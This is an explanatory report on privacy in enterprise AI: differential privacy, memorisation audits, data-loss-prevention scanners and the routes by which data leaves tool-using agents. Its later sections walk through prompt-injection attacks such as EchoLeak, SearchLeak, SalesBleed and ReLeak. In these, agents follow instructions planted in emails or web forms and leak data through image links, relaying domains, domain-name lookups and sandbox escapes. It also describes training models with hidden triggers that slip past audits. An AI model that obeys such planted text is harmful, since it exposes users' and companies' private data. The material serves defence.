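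| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, no DP | GPT-2 1.5B, released in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Supported claims in science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The science articles in the last row date from after 2020, so VaultGemma's training data probably included them and GPT-2's could not have, yet VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2.

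A company is more likely to take an ordinary model and apply DP only to its own fine-tuning, which is far cheaper and leaves the model's existing knowledge largely intact. Ramesh and colleagues tried this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using Wikipedia articles on AI products that did not exist when it was trained. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With DP, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε = 8, so at the stricter setting fine-tuning taught the model no measurable facts about these products.

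They also taught the small model GPT-2 invented facts at controlled frequencies. Without DP, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 training passes. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, not even those that appeared 60 times per pass. There were only five facts at each frequency, so the thresholds are rough. But the result makes sense because DP-SGD suppresses whatever is rare, whether it is a customer's phone number or a detail about a product. The company could probably still teach its assistant the house style, which thousands of tickets share. It should keep product facts in a manual that the assistant can search.

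A DP guarantee also covers only the stage of training that used DP. Fine-tuning with DP does not protect secrets that the base model had already memorised. If the base model was trained with DP, data added in later fine-tuning is still unprotected unless that stage uses DP too. VaultGemma, for example, leaked personal details in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, which did not use DP.

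### Which secrets are covered?

It is hard to tell from ε alone whether a password is safe. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) connects the two using min-entropy, which measures how hard a secret is to guess. If the most likely value of the secret has probability *p*, the min-entropy is −log₂ *p* bits. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 equally likely values, so its min-entropy is 13.3 bits.

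Someone who has never seen the model and makes *m* guesses at a secret with min-entropy *H* succeeds with probability at most *m* × 2^−*H*. Under pure ε-DP, access to the model can multiply this limit by at most e^ε. To keep the attacker's chance of success below a chosen risk τ, it is therefore enough that

$$H\ge \varepsilon\log_2 e+\log_2\frac{m}{\tau}$$

If an attacker gets one guess and its chance of success must be at most 1%, the secret needs 9.5 bits at ε = 2, of which 2.9 account for ε and 6.6 for the 1% limit. At ε = 8 it needs 18.2 bits. If the secret occurs in ten records, the group bound raises ε from 2 to 20 and the requirement to 35.5 bits.

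| Secret | Bits | ε = 2, one copy | ε = 8, one copy | ε = 2, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random four-digit PIN | 13.3 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Random nine-digit number | 29.9 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Random password of 12 letters and digits | 71.5 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

"Not covered" means that the guarantee permits a risk above 1%, not that the secret will leak. For the PIN at ε = 8, it permits a success rate of up to 30%. Che and colleagues prove that the rule is exact for single-copy secrets whose values are all equally likely, meaning that below the threshold, some procedure that satisfies ε-DP leaks the secret at a rate above τ.

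Real secrets are usually easier to guess than random ones. If a tenth of customers choose 1234 as their PIN, the min-entropy is only 3.3 bits, and no useful ε can protect it. The calculation must also account for what the attacker already knows. A nine-digit number is no harder to guess than a four-digit PIN for someone who knows its first five digits.

The last column shows why deduplication and DP complement each other. Removing nine of the ten copies lowers the requirement from 35.5 bits to 9.5 without extra noise. DP then protects the remaining copy, for which deduplication provides no guarantee.

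Deduplication matters even more in practice because DP-SGD normally provides (ε, δ)-DP rather than pure ε-DP. For one copy, this makes little difference, since it only adds δ to the attacker's chance of success. With ten copies at ε = 2, however, the group bound multiplies δ by about 76 million. A typical δ of 10⁻⁵ then exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for any secret in the table, including the password. More careful accounting can improve the bound, but removing the copies is simpler.

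In experiments so far, DP has prevented extraction much better than these worst cases suggest. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m with DP at ε up to 16 on data containing up to eight copies of each canary, and extracted none of the canaries. Without DP, their measure of memorisation rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.552 for eight. So a company that uses DP at ε = 8 has probably stopped the known extraction attacks, even if it can't prove that it has stopped all possible ones.

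### Audits that pass a leaking model

Differential privacy usually slows training and makes models less accurate, so many developers will train without its guarantee and test the model for memorisation instead. A common test uses the model's loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. If the loss on a training record is unusually low compared with the loss on similar text outside the training data, the model has probably memorised the record.

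Such an audit checks for the secret only in the context where it originally appeared. Che and colleagues fine-tuned two open models of about 1.5 billion parameters to reveal a secret in response to an unrelated trigger, but not in response to its original context. The trigger recovered the secret in at least 98% of attempts, while the original context almost never did.

The best standard audit caught between 8% and 23% of secrets one or two tokens long, at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen text. It caught at least 94% of 16-token secrets, because a long secret leaves more of a pattern in the weights. A more compute-intensive audit, which trains extra models for comparison, detected the secrets at every length. But when Che and colleagues moved the secret out of the weights and into the software that serves the model, even that audit did no better than chance.

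Deleting the secret afterwards also failed to prevent extraction. Che and colleagues applied two methods for making a model forget a text until a standard check no longer detected the secret. The trigger still recovered it in 81% to 100% of attempts.

Only someone who controls the training run can build such a trigger, and they have to do it deliberately, so this mainly concerns companies that buy fine-tuning from an outside supplier. But the same weakness also occurs by accident, as it did in ChatGPT, which passed the prefix test and still leaked training data.

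Loss-based audits can also raise false alarms. Che and colleagues trained a model to give a secret and 255 decoys almost equal probability. A loss-based audit flagged the secret every time, but an attacker with 16 guesses found it in only one of 16 trials. Auditors therefore need to attempt extraction as well as measure loss. They also need canaries that are hard to guess. In one of the tests by Che and colleagues, guessing alone reproduced 32% of the canaries below the min-entropy threshold, so extracting those would not have proved that the model had memorized them.

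### Changing the records or filtering the output

Another approach is to remove secrets from the records before training. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, compared several ways of doing this against DP-SGD at ε = 8. They generated 5,000 fictional patient records and added 1 to 64 copies of records for each of 100 canary patients, whose secrets were invented drug names. They then fine-tuned two open models and measured how strongly each model predicted the secret drug.

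- **Removing personal data.** An automatic tool replaced names, addresses and similar details with placeholders. It left the drug names in place, and the models leaked them about as much as with no protection.
- **Rewriting.** A language model paraphrased each record. When Zhao and colleagues also told it to replace rare details with plausible fictional ones, leakage fell sharply and the fine-tuned models predicted new records almost as well as without protection.
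- **Skipping tokens.** A method called Goldfish loss leaves some tokens, here a quarter, out of the training objective, so that the model never learns a passage in full. The models learned well but still leaked.
- **DP-SGD.** This protected the secrets even at 64 copies, but the models learned less than with most of the other methods.

Rewriting with the extra instruction gave the best balance, though the test favors this method. A good rewriting model will replace an invented drug name because it looks odd, but might leave an ordinary-looking salary or diagnosis. Rewriting also doesn't guarantee privacy, and the company must give another model access to every record.

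An output filter can block responses that match the training data word for word. Che and colleagues cite earlier work that concluded such filters give a false sense of privacy, because they mask memorised text without removing it. A response with a few words changed can pass the filter and still reveal the same information, and a filter that looks for long matches will miss short strings such as phone numbers.

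*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) proposes fine-tuning two models on different sets of records and combining their predictions at each token, so that neither model alone can make a token much more likely. For all but a few tokens, the method uses the original model's probabilities. In the paper's tests, it gave the best protection of the methods of its type, with no visible loss of quality. The paper also proves a limit on what an attacker can learn under certain assumptions. But the protection only works if at least one of the two models has not learned the secret. A customer whose details appear in both sets of records is therefore not protected, which is another reason to remove duplicates first.

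### Data the agent reads while working

Deduplication and differential privacy don't protect a personnel file that a company's assistant opens while working, because the file was never in the training data. The model can still copy a salary from the file into an email.

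## What does pattern-based data loss prevention catch, and what does it miss?

Data loss prevention (DLP) software could stop an agent from emailing sensitive data, because it inspects the text itself, wherever the model got it. DLP works well on data with a fixed format, such as card numbers and email addresses. It does worse on names, street addresses and unfamiliar kinds of access key, and it often misses information that is sensitive only because of what it means or who receives it.

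### How scanners recognise sensitive data

The simplest scanners use regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. Cloudflare's *PII detection*, the manual for a commercial scanner of personally identifiable information (PII), gives the example of employee numbers made up of "EMP-" and six digits. The expression `EMP-[0-9]{6}` matches every such number and very little else. But an expression for sixteen digits matches order numbers and tracking codes as well as payment card numbers.

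A checksum rules out most of the wrong matches. The last digit of a card number makes the whole number pass the Luhn check:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit exceeds 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits. The total must be divisible by 10.

In the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which add up to 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes. If someone mistypes the second-to-last digit as 7, it doubles to 14, whose digits add up to 5 instead of the correct 2. The total is then 33, and the number fails. Only one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes, so the check removes about 90% of accidental matches. International bank account numbers have a stricter check that about one in 97 random strings passes.

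Passport numbers and many other identifiers have no universal checksum, so scanners look for a nearby keyword such as "passport", which people often leave out. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) had a language model relabel a public collection of test sentences. Across five kinds of identifier, only 54% of the examples labeled genuine both before and after relabeling contained a word naming the identifier. The share was 88% for passport numbers but 29% for card numbers. A rule that required such a word would miss nearly half of these examples, although scanners could use the checksum to detect card numbers instead.

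Exact matching looks for known values instead of relying on their format. The company supplies a list of these values, such as its customers' account numbers, and the scanner stores a hash of each, a short code computed from the value. It then hashes candidate strings in outgoing text and checks for matches among the stored hashes. A salary alone could match an unrelated number, so a sensible rule would require a name and a salary from the same payroll row.

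Document fingerprinting applies the same idea to longer text. The scanner hashes overlapping runs of words in a document, such as a contract, and flags any message that shares enough of them. It can recognise a copied clause but can miss a summary in different words, which may share no runs with the original.

Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to identify names of people, places and organisations from the surrounding words. Presidio, a widely used open-source scanner from Microsoft, combines it with regular expressions. Language-model classifiers use more of the context. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, has 1.5 billion parameters and sorts private data into eight categories. A company can also ask a general-purpose model to list the sensitive items in a text.

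Sensitivity labels don't rely on scanning content. An employee or a program marks a document "Confidential", and a policy determines what other software may do with it. This can protect information that no scanner would recognise, provided the document is labelled and every program checks the label.

### Where to put the scanner

An agent's work passes through four places where a scanner can read it.

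| Position | What the scanner reads | What a block achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The user's request and the rest of the context sent with it | Keeps data from an outside company that runs the model |
| Tool results | Files, emails and web pages the agent has fetched | Keeps data out of the context, so the model can neither use nor leak it |
| Tool-call arguments | The text and recipient of an email, or a web address | Stops data before the tool sends it |
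| Final replies | The agent's answer | Keeps data from a user who has no right to it |

Scanning prompts and tool results can't catch text the model memorized in training, because that text first appears in the model's output. A company worried about both the old tickets and the personnel files therefore needs to scan final replies and the arguments to every tool that can send data, since a scanner on the email tool doesn't check web requests.

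*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway through which PayPal's software reaches language models. For use cases that need it, the gateway scans prompts with pattern rules and an in-house detection model before sending them to an outside provider. Each use case has its own policy. The gateway can block the request, mask the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the model's response. If the scan doesn't finish, the gateway doesn't send the request.

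Masking data can prevent the model from doing its task, because a model can't apply an age limit to a date of birth it can't see. Replacing real values with substitutes avoids this problem, but it protects the data only from the model's provider. If the model responds with an instruction to send an email, the gateway would restore the real values before the email tool runs, and the recipient would see them.

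### Accuracy on personal data

Judging a scanner requires both recall, the share of sensitive items it finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Many tests combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

A rule-based scanner can be nearly perfect on data with a regular format. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio found every email address in two datasets without a false alarm, and nearly every phone number. Its precision and recall for locations were only 0.52 to 0.62. It found every date, but only 13% of the items it flagged as dates needed masking.

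Privacy Filter shows a similar pattern. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested it on 32 benchmarks without further training. On English customer-support messages, the closest match to the company's tickets, its F1 score was 0.98 for email addresses and 0.92 for phone numbers, but 0.39 for people's names and 0.30 for postal addresses. Across all types, it found 84% of the items, but slightly more than half of its flags were wrong. Its overall F1 of 0.60 was still higher than Presidio's 0.43.

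The scores for names and addresses probably understate how well the filter hides them. Uppala required the filter to mark exactly the same characters as the label, so marking "Dr Maria Lopez" instead of "Maria Lopez" counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though masking it would hide the name. *REDACT*, by Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), reports that Privacy Filter scored 0.17 on another benchmark when the boundaries had to match and 0.51 when any overlap with an item of the same type was enough.

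The REDACT benchmark consists of invented records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal information. The most sensitive types include health, religion, ethnicity, criminal offences and dates of birth. The table shows results on a sample of 1,000 records, counting overlapping matches as correct.

| Detector | F1, all types | Recall, most sensitive types |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.20 | 0.07 |
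| GLiNER, a small model that looks for any type the user names | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Presidio's average is low partly because it missed almost every item of many types, so the average is a poor guide to how it handles card numbers. It also found only 2% of abbreviated items, such as initials or the last four digits of an identity number, while Claude found 84%. The language models may have done better partly because the records were invented and often state a person's religion or illness plainly. Real messages are likely to be vaguer, though current models may also be better than the two tested.

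Fewer tests cover commercial services. *Detecting Contextually Sensitive Data with AI* (Telkamp, Rabier and colleagues, 2025) measured how well scanners identify the type of personal data in table columns. Google Cloud DLP had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.32. A small open model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.93. Google's recall rose to 0.63 when the task was only to detect whether a column was sensitive, so it had probably flagged some of the columns it missed earlier but labeled them as the wrong type.

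All these scores depend on unreliable labels. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) reports that many of the filter's apparent errors on one benchmark were mistakes in the answer key. Hsu and Berlin found that another benchmark labels the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, though nothing in it mentions a passport. Under their own stricter labels, most of the original positives for five types of identifier no longer counted. Two other language models agreed with the new labels in about 70% of a sample of these disputed cases. Both groups had an interest in the outcome because they were evaluating their own detectors, but the passport label is hard to defend.

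### Other languages

A scanner that works on English text may fail in other languages or countries, because identity numbers, addresses and names differ. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared three approaches in 13 language and country combinations, including Polish, Hindi, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese. One was their own system, RECAP, which uses regular expressions for identifiers with a fixed format and GPT-4o for names, addresses, usernames and passwords. GPT-4o then chooses between conflicting labels and checks whether short numbers, such as ages, make sense in context.

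| Approach | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Named-entity recognition | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| RECAP | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Even the best approach missed about two items in five. RECAP's lead over GPT-4o suggests that fixed patterns still help a language model. Its lead over named-entity recognition is less informative, because the entity models covered only a few general categories, while RECAP looked for more than 300 types. In Swedish, the entity model found 81% of the items it was scored on, compared with RECAP's 69%, but its score covered about a sixth as many items. The test counted only matches with exact boundaries, which lowered every score.

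Privacy Filter did as well on customer-support messages in French, German and Spanish as in English. But in a separate test on encyclopedic text, its F1 score for people's names was 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. The filter wasn't designed for that kind of text, so the gap between languages matters more than the scores. Uppala suspects that the training data covered some languages poorly. An unfamiliar alphabet doesn't explain the gap, because Hindi names scored 0.27, higher than names in several languages that use the Latin alphabet.

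A company can partly make up for this with its own examples. Uppala fine-tuned an older, smaller model on 100 labelled support messages in French, German or Spanish, and it outscored Privacy Filter. However, Uppala gave the fine-tuned model credit for partial overlaps but required exact matches from Privacy Filter, so beating Privacy Filter probably takes more examples than this result suggests.

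### Passwords and access keys

Pattern matching can miss access keys even though software generates them in fixed formats. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, tested nine scanners on 194 credentials found in the code that one organisation's web applications sent to visitors' browsers. Gorijala's own scanner, SecretSifter, performed best. It found 78% of the credentials, and 86% of its flags were correct. TruffleHog, the best of the others, found 37%, and 90% of its flags were correct. SecretFinder found almost as many as TruffleHog but raised 1,402 false alarms, and only 4% of its flags were correct. Twenty-seven of the credentials were missed by all nine scanners.

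Detection depended heavily on the key's format. TruffleHog found all 11 JSON web tokens, a kind of login token that starts with a recognisable prefix. It found none of the 54 subscription keys for Microsoft's Azure API Management service, which are strings of 32 hexadecimal characters and look much like the file fingerprints common in such code.

Choosing rules for the formats a company uses helps a lot. On a subset of 129 credentials, six extra rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7% to 50%. This estimate is optimistic because Gorijala chose the rules to match the test's most common formats. Gorijala did use a version of SecretSifter published before the test existed, and a language model with no access to the tool wrote most of the answer key. But the results come from one organisation and cover compressed browser code rather than ordinary messages.

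The words around a key in an email may make it easier to recognise. A password that a customer invented is harder to recognise because it has no format, so a pattern has nothing to match in a ticket that contains only "try Bluebell77".

### What a pattern cannot express

Suppose a board paper sets out the company's plan to buy a competitor in March. Fingerprinting would catch an email that quotes a paragraph from the paper, but it would miss an assistant telling a supplier that "we should hold off on the new warehouse, since we'll have theirs by spring". That remark contains no identifier, no confidential name and no phrase from the paper. A language-model classifier might catch it, but only if its instructions mentioned the planned purchase, and then the instructions would also contain the secret.

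Other facts become sensitive only in combination. "The only part-time engineer in Leeds" and "on sick leave since May" could each appear in an ordinary email, but together they reveal a colleague's health without naming anyone. Sensitivity also depends on the setting. Telkamp and colleagues point out that a hospital's coordinates, harmless in most places, can be dangerous to publish in a war zone.

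The researchers also tested whether written guidance helps. They gave language models nine invented humanitarian tables containing sensitive data and 14 published tables that contained none. GPT-4o-mini flagged every sensitive table, but fewer than half of the tables it flagged were sensitive. When the researchers added the relevant country's data-sharing rules, that share rose to 69%, and the model still missed none. With so few tables the exact figures mean little, but it makes sense that a classifier can use context once somebody has written it down.

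For an agent's email, the missing context is often the recipient, which a scanner that reads only the body of the message never sees.

### A day's worth of alerts

Even a highly accurate scanner produces many false alarms when sensitive messages are rare. Suppose the company's assistant sends 2,000 messages a day, of which 1% are sensitive. The scanner catches 95% of the sensitive messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

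Of the 20 sensitive messages, it catches 19 and misses one. Of the 1,980 harmless messages, it flags about 20. Staff therefore receive 39 alerts a day, about half of them false, while one sensitive message gets out. In general, if a share *s* of messages is sensitive, recall is *r* and the false-positive rate is *f*, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rs}{rs+f(1-s)}$$

The scanner's precision here is 49%. If only one message in a thousand were sensitive, it would be 9%. Cloudflare warns customers against a related mistake, blocking every prompt that contains any personal data. Because names and dates are so common in ordinary conversation, it recommends starting with a few categories, such as card numbers.

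How much protection a given recall provides also depends on whether the scanner blocks the whole message or masks only the items it finds. Suppose a message contains five sensitive items, and the scanner has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Blocking fails only if the scanner misses all five, which is extremely unlikely. Masking is less disruptive, but it works only if the scanner finds all five. The chance of that is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly a quarter of such messages would leak at least one item.

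All of these figures concern data in its ordinary form. Recall can be much lower when an attacker gets the agent to disguise the data first.

### The Copilot labelling fault

A scanner or label can also fail because other software doesn't act on it. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions using the emails and documents a user can open. Companies can set a DLP policy that keeps anything labelled "Confidential" out of its answers. In January 2026, Copilot Chat was summarising emails with that label despite such policies.

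According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the fault on January 21. In advisory CW1226324, dated February 3, Microsoft blamed a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and by February 10 it was rolling out a fix. When the site's author tested the repaired policy with a labelled email about an invented project, Copilot returned a message that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content.

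Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that the fault did not give "anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, since the user had written the affected emails. Microsoft also said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the emails.

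The incident was therefore less serious than a leak to an outsider, but the policy still failed at its purpose of keeping these emails away from the model. An agent that can also send messages could pass on text that wrongly enters its context. A more accurate classifier wouldn't have helped, because the labels were correct, but a simple test might have caught the failure. A company could put a labelled email containing a fake secret in every folder and ask the assistant about it. Office365ITPros notes that Sent Items is an obvious folder to check.

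### The case for DLP

DLP takes little enough compute to run on everything. Hsu and Berlin's detector has 141 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and they trained it in 25 minutes on four GPUs. They compared it with three detectors two to ten times its size, after adjusting all of them to raise few false alarms on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Theirs had the highest recall in nine of 14 comparisons, even under the benchmarks' original labels. They suggest using such a model as a first stage, so that slower, more expensive checks examine only what it flags.

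Pattern rules are also easy to audit. A reviewer can read a regular expression, rerun it on the same message and get the same result. A company can show which rule blocked an email and test a new rule on last month's messages before turning it on. It is much harder to explain why a language model let a message through.

DLP is most useful against accidental leaks, because nobody is trying to evade it. An assistant that forwards a whole thread when one line would do may include a card number or an access key in its normal format, which a scanner has a good chance of catching. The scanner can catch these whether they came from an email or from the model's weights. Scanning the support tickets before fine-tuning would also keep the model from memorising many such items.

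Sasidharan and colleagues, PayPal engineers who run a scanner on a large company's traffic, write that DLP "reduces exposure rather than guaranteeing that no sensitive value is ever sent". They use it alongside contracts with the model providers and rules about which data each application may handle. For the company assistant, blocking card numbers, known key formats and matches with the payroll would be a good start. Flagging every name would produce so many false alarms that those alerts would be hard to find, and it would still miss the remark about the warehouse.

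## Through which channels can data leave an agent that uses tools?

Data can leave an agent through any action that makes one computer contact another, including loading an image, looking up a domain name or saving a file that other software later processes. In three of the four attacks on commercial products described below, the data left through a service the product already trusted. On the victim's network, the traffic would have looked ordinary or not appeared. Researchers demonstrated all four attacks, and none of their published accounts names a victim.

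### How each channel carries data

A web address can carry data as well as name a page, because the part after the domain name goes to the server, which can record it. Search sites receive people's search terms this way, and an attacker can receive a password the same way.

If an agent's reply contains an image, the user's browser requests it as soon as the reply appears, which sends any text the model put in the image's address to the server. A link carries data in the same way, but someone has to click it. Zenity's *zero click attacks when ttps resurface across platforms* describes Johann Rehberger's demonstration of the image method on a Bing agent in June 2023. Attackers can still use this method when a product displays images from external servers.

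An agent that fetches web pages can leak data without the user's browser, because the model can put the data in a web address that the agent's software then requests. Search queries can also contain sensitive data. An ordinary search engine won't pass a query on to an attacker, but an attacker who runs the search tool can read every query the agent sends to it.

Email is the most obvious channel and can carry whole documents. Public posts are just as effective, because an attacker can read any data the agent includes in a comment on a website.

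Many agents also write and run short programs, for example to draw a chart. A program with network access can send files directly, and it can compress or encode them first so that a scanner doesn't recognize the contents. Providers therefore run such code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, but the isolation can fail. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a malicious document that opened a two-way connection out of Microsoft 365 Copilot's sandbox, which let the attacker read each answer before deciding what to ask next.

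Domain-name lookups are a less obvious channel. Before contacting a domain, a computer has to look up the domain's numerical address. A lookup for any name ending in example.com normally goes to a server chosen by the owner of example.com, so text at the front of the name reaches the owner even if a firewall then blocks the connection. A full domain name can't be longer than 253 characters, so leaking a long document would take many lookups.

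An agent can also save private data in a file that an outsider has permission to open. Even if no outsider opens the file, it may leak data when it contains a web address that other software requests automatically.

Persistent memory, the notes some agents keep between conversations, doesn't send data out by itself, but it can carry a secret or a planted instruction into a later task where the agent can. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports an attack called CoSnitch, which planted false entries in Copilot's memory as one step in a chain that leaked data. Microsoft patched it in 2026.

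The last channel is third-party tools. Many agents connect to these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server sends the agent's software a list of tools with a description of each, and the software adds the list to the context. When the agent calls one of these tools, the server carries out the call.

Whoever runs a tool's server receives everything the model puts in the arguments, which may be more than the tool needs. The operator also writes the tool's descriptions and results, so a malicious operator can plant instructions in them as well as collect data. Other add-ons carry similar risks. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a malicious add-on, called a Skill, for Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent. The Skill could take commands from an attacker's server and send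 back Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history.

### Who would notice?

Ordinary network monitoring records which outside addresses a company's computers contact. Most web traffic is encrypted, so monitoring usually doesn't capture the contents unless the company has set it up to decrypt traffic. If the agent runs on its provider's servers, the company's monitoring doesn't capture the agent's own requests.

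| Channel | What a person sees | What ordinary network monitoring shows |
|---|---|---|
| Image that loads automatically | At most an odd or broken image | A request from the user's browser, perhaps to a familiar domain |
| Link | The link, though not necessarily the data in its address | A request, once someone clicks |
| Web fetch or search query | An entry in the agent's activity log, if the product has one | The destination, if the agent runs on the company's network |
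| Email | Usually a copy in the Sent folder | A normal mail connection; a separate mail scanner may read the message |
| Public post | The post, if anyone looks | Normal traffic to a known site, or nothing if the agent runs elsewhere |
| Code with network access | Perhaps the code, often only its result | The destination, or nothing if the code runs on the provider's servers |
| Domain-name lookup | Nothing | Nothing in web logs; the name appears in lookup logs if the company keeps them |
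| Shared file | The file, though not necessarily what other software does with it | Usually nothing, because the transfer happens inside a cloud service |
| Persistent memory | A saved note, if the product displays its memory | Nothing |
| Third-party tool server | Perhaps the name of the tool | A connection to a server the company has approved, if the agent runs on its network |

An email tool can leak a lot of data at once, but it usually leaves a copy that someone can find later. Image requests and domain lookups carry less data each time but are much easier to miss.

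### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

EchoLeak, an attack that the security firm Aim Security published in June 2025, stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that anyone could send the email and that the recipient didn't have to click anything. Microsoft's classifiers, which screened incoming text for injected instructions, missed the email because it read like instructions for its human recipient.

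When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot loaded the email into its context. The planted instructions could then make Copilot use anything else in that context, including the chat history and any mail, files or Teams messages it had retrieved.

The data was sent out as part of an image's address. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its replies, but it failed to recognise some ways of writing them. The browser could load images only from a list of allowed domains, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams domain, hosted a service that would fetch other addresses on request. The browser sent the image request to this service, which passed the data on to the attacker.

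The researchers could also keep Copilot from citing the email as a source, so the employee had even less to notice. Ravia believes no customer setting would have prevented the attack. Aim had reported it to Microsoft in January, and Willison (2025) noted on June 11 that the fix was in place.

The SearchLeak attack, which the security firm Varonis published in June 2026, required one click. A link to Copilot's search page could include a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions (Taler, *SearchLeak*, 2026). Because the link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, ordinary link filters probably would not have flagged it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

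The instructions could reach the employee's mail, calendar and indexed company files. Even an email's subject line can be valuable, since it may contain a one-time login code.

The data again left through an image. Microsoft's software disabled images in Copilot's replies only after each reply was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. This time the approved domain was Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from addresses that users supply. The employee would have seen Copilot working for a moment and perhaps an odd reply. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

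### SalesBleed

Agentforce is a Salesforce product for building agents that work with customer records. In an attack called SalesBleed, the security firm Zenity entered instructions in the public web forms that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. The instructions went straight into the company's records, and an Agentforce agent followed them when it later processed the entry.

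Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that an Agentforce agent could look up other customers' records and leak details such as company names and deal sizes. Zenity asked only for these details, but the agent's query tool could reach much more. The attacker needed no Salesforce account, and no employee had to click anything.

In an attack on a Salesforce agent, data left through domain-name lookups. The attack got past Salesforce's Trusted URLs control, which was supposed to remove untrusted addresses from the agent's output. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, Salesforce finished fixing it on August 18, and Zenity published its findings on September 24.

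### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to click anything.

All three attacks began like EchoLeak. An outsider sent an email, and Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary question from an employee. Copilot could then read whatever the employee had permission to see. The attacks differed in how the data got out.

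| Exit | How the data left | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The browser loaded an image through Bing, whose servers passed the data to the attacker | November 15 |
| Generated file | Copilot saved an Office document or PDF with data in a link, and Microsoft's servers sent the data out while processing the file | November 11 |
| Code interpreter | Code broke through the sandbox's network restrictions and sent the data directly | September 17 |

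The second attack would have been especially hard for an employee to spot. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. The third attack contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which guaranteed that the code interpreter had no incoming or outgoing network traffic.

Microsoft fixed all three flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But Cato had reported all three by August 20, so the image channel stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of the three attacks, and that Cato concluded "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

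### Exits through trusted domains

A list of approved domains restricts where the first request goes, but not what the receiving server does next. Teams in EchoLeak, and Bing in SearchLeak and ReLeak, were approved destinations that forwarded the data to an unapproved one. Taler therefore advises companies to treat any approved domain that fetches URLs that others supply as a possible route for data to leave.

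An approved domain can also change owner. In ForcedLeak, an earlier attack on Agentforce, the data went to an expired domain that was still on the approved list. Varonis points out that data sent there would not trigger outbound traffic alerts. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce responded in September 2025 by preventing agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. SalesBleed bypassed this kind of control less than a year later.

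The fixes closed particular channels but left the underlying weakness, which is that the model can follow instructions in text from outsiders. SearchLeak and ReLeak both used Bing as a relay, even though Microsoft had patched SearchLeak before Cato reported its own version. New features also added channels. Two of the three ReLeak attacks relied on Copilot's ability to create files and run code. A company should recheck its agent's channels whenever the product gains a feature.

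### Hidden requests in a controlled test

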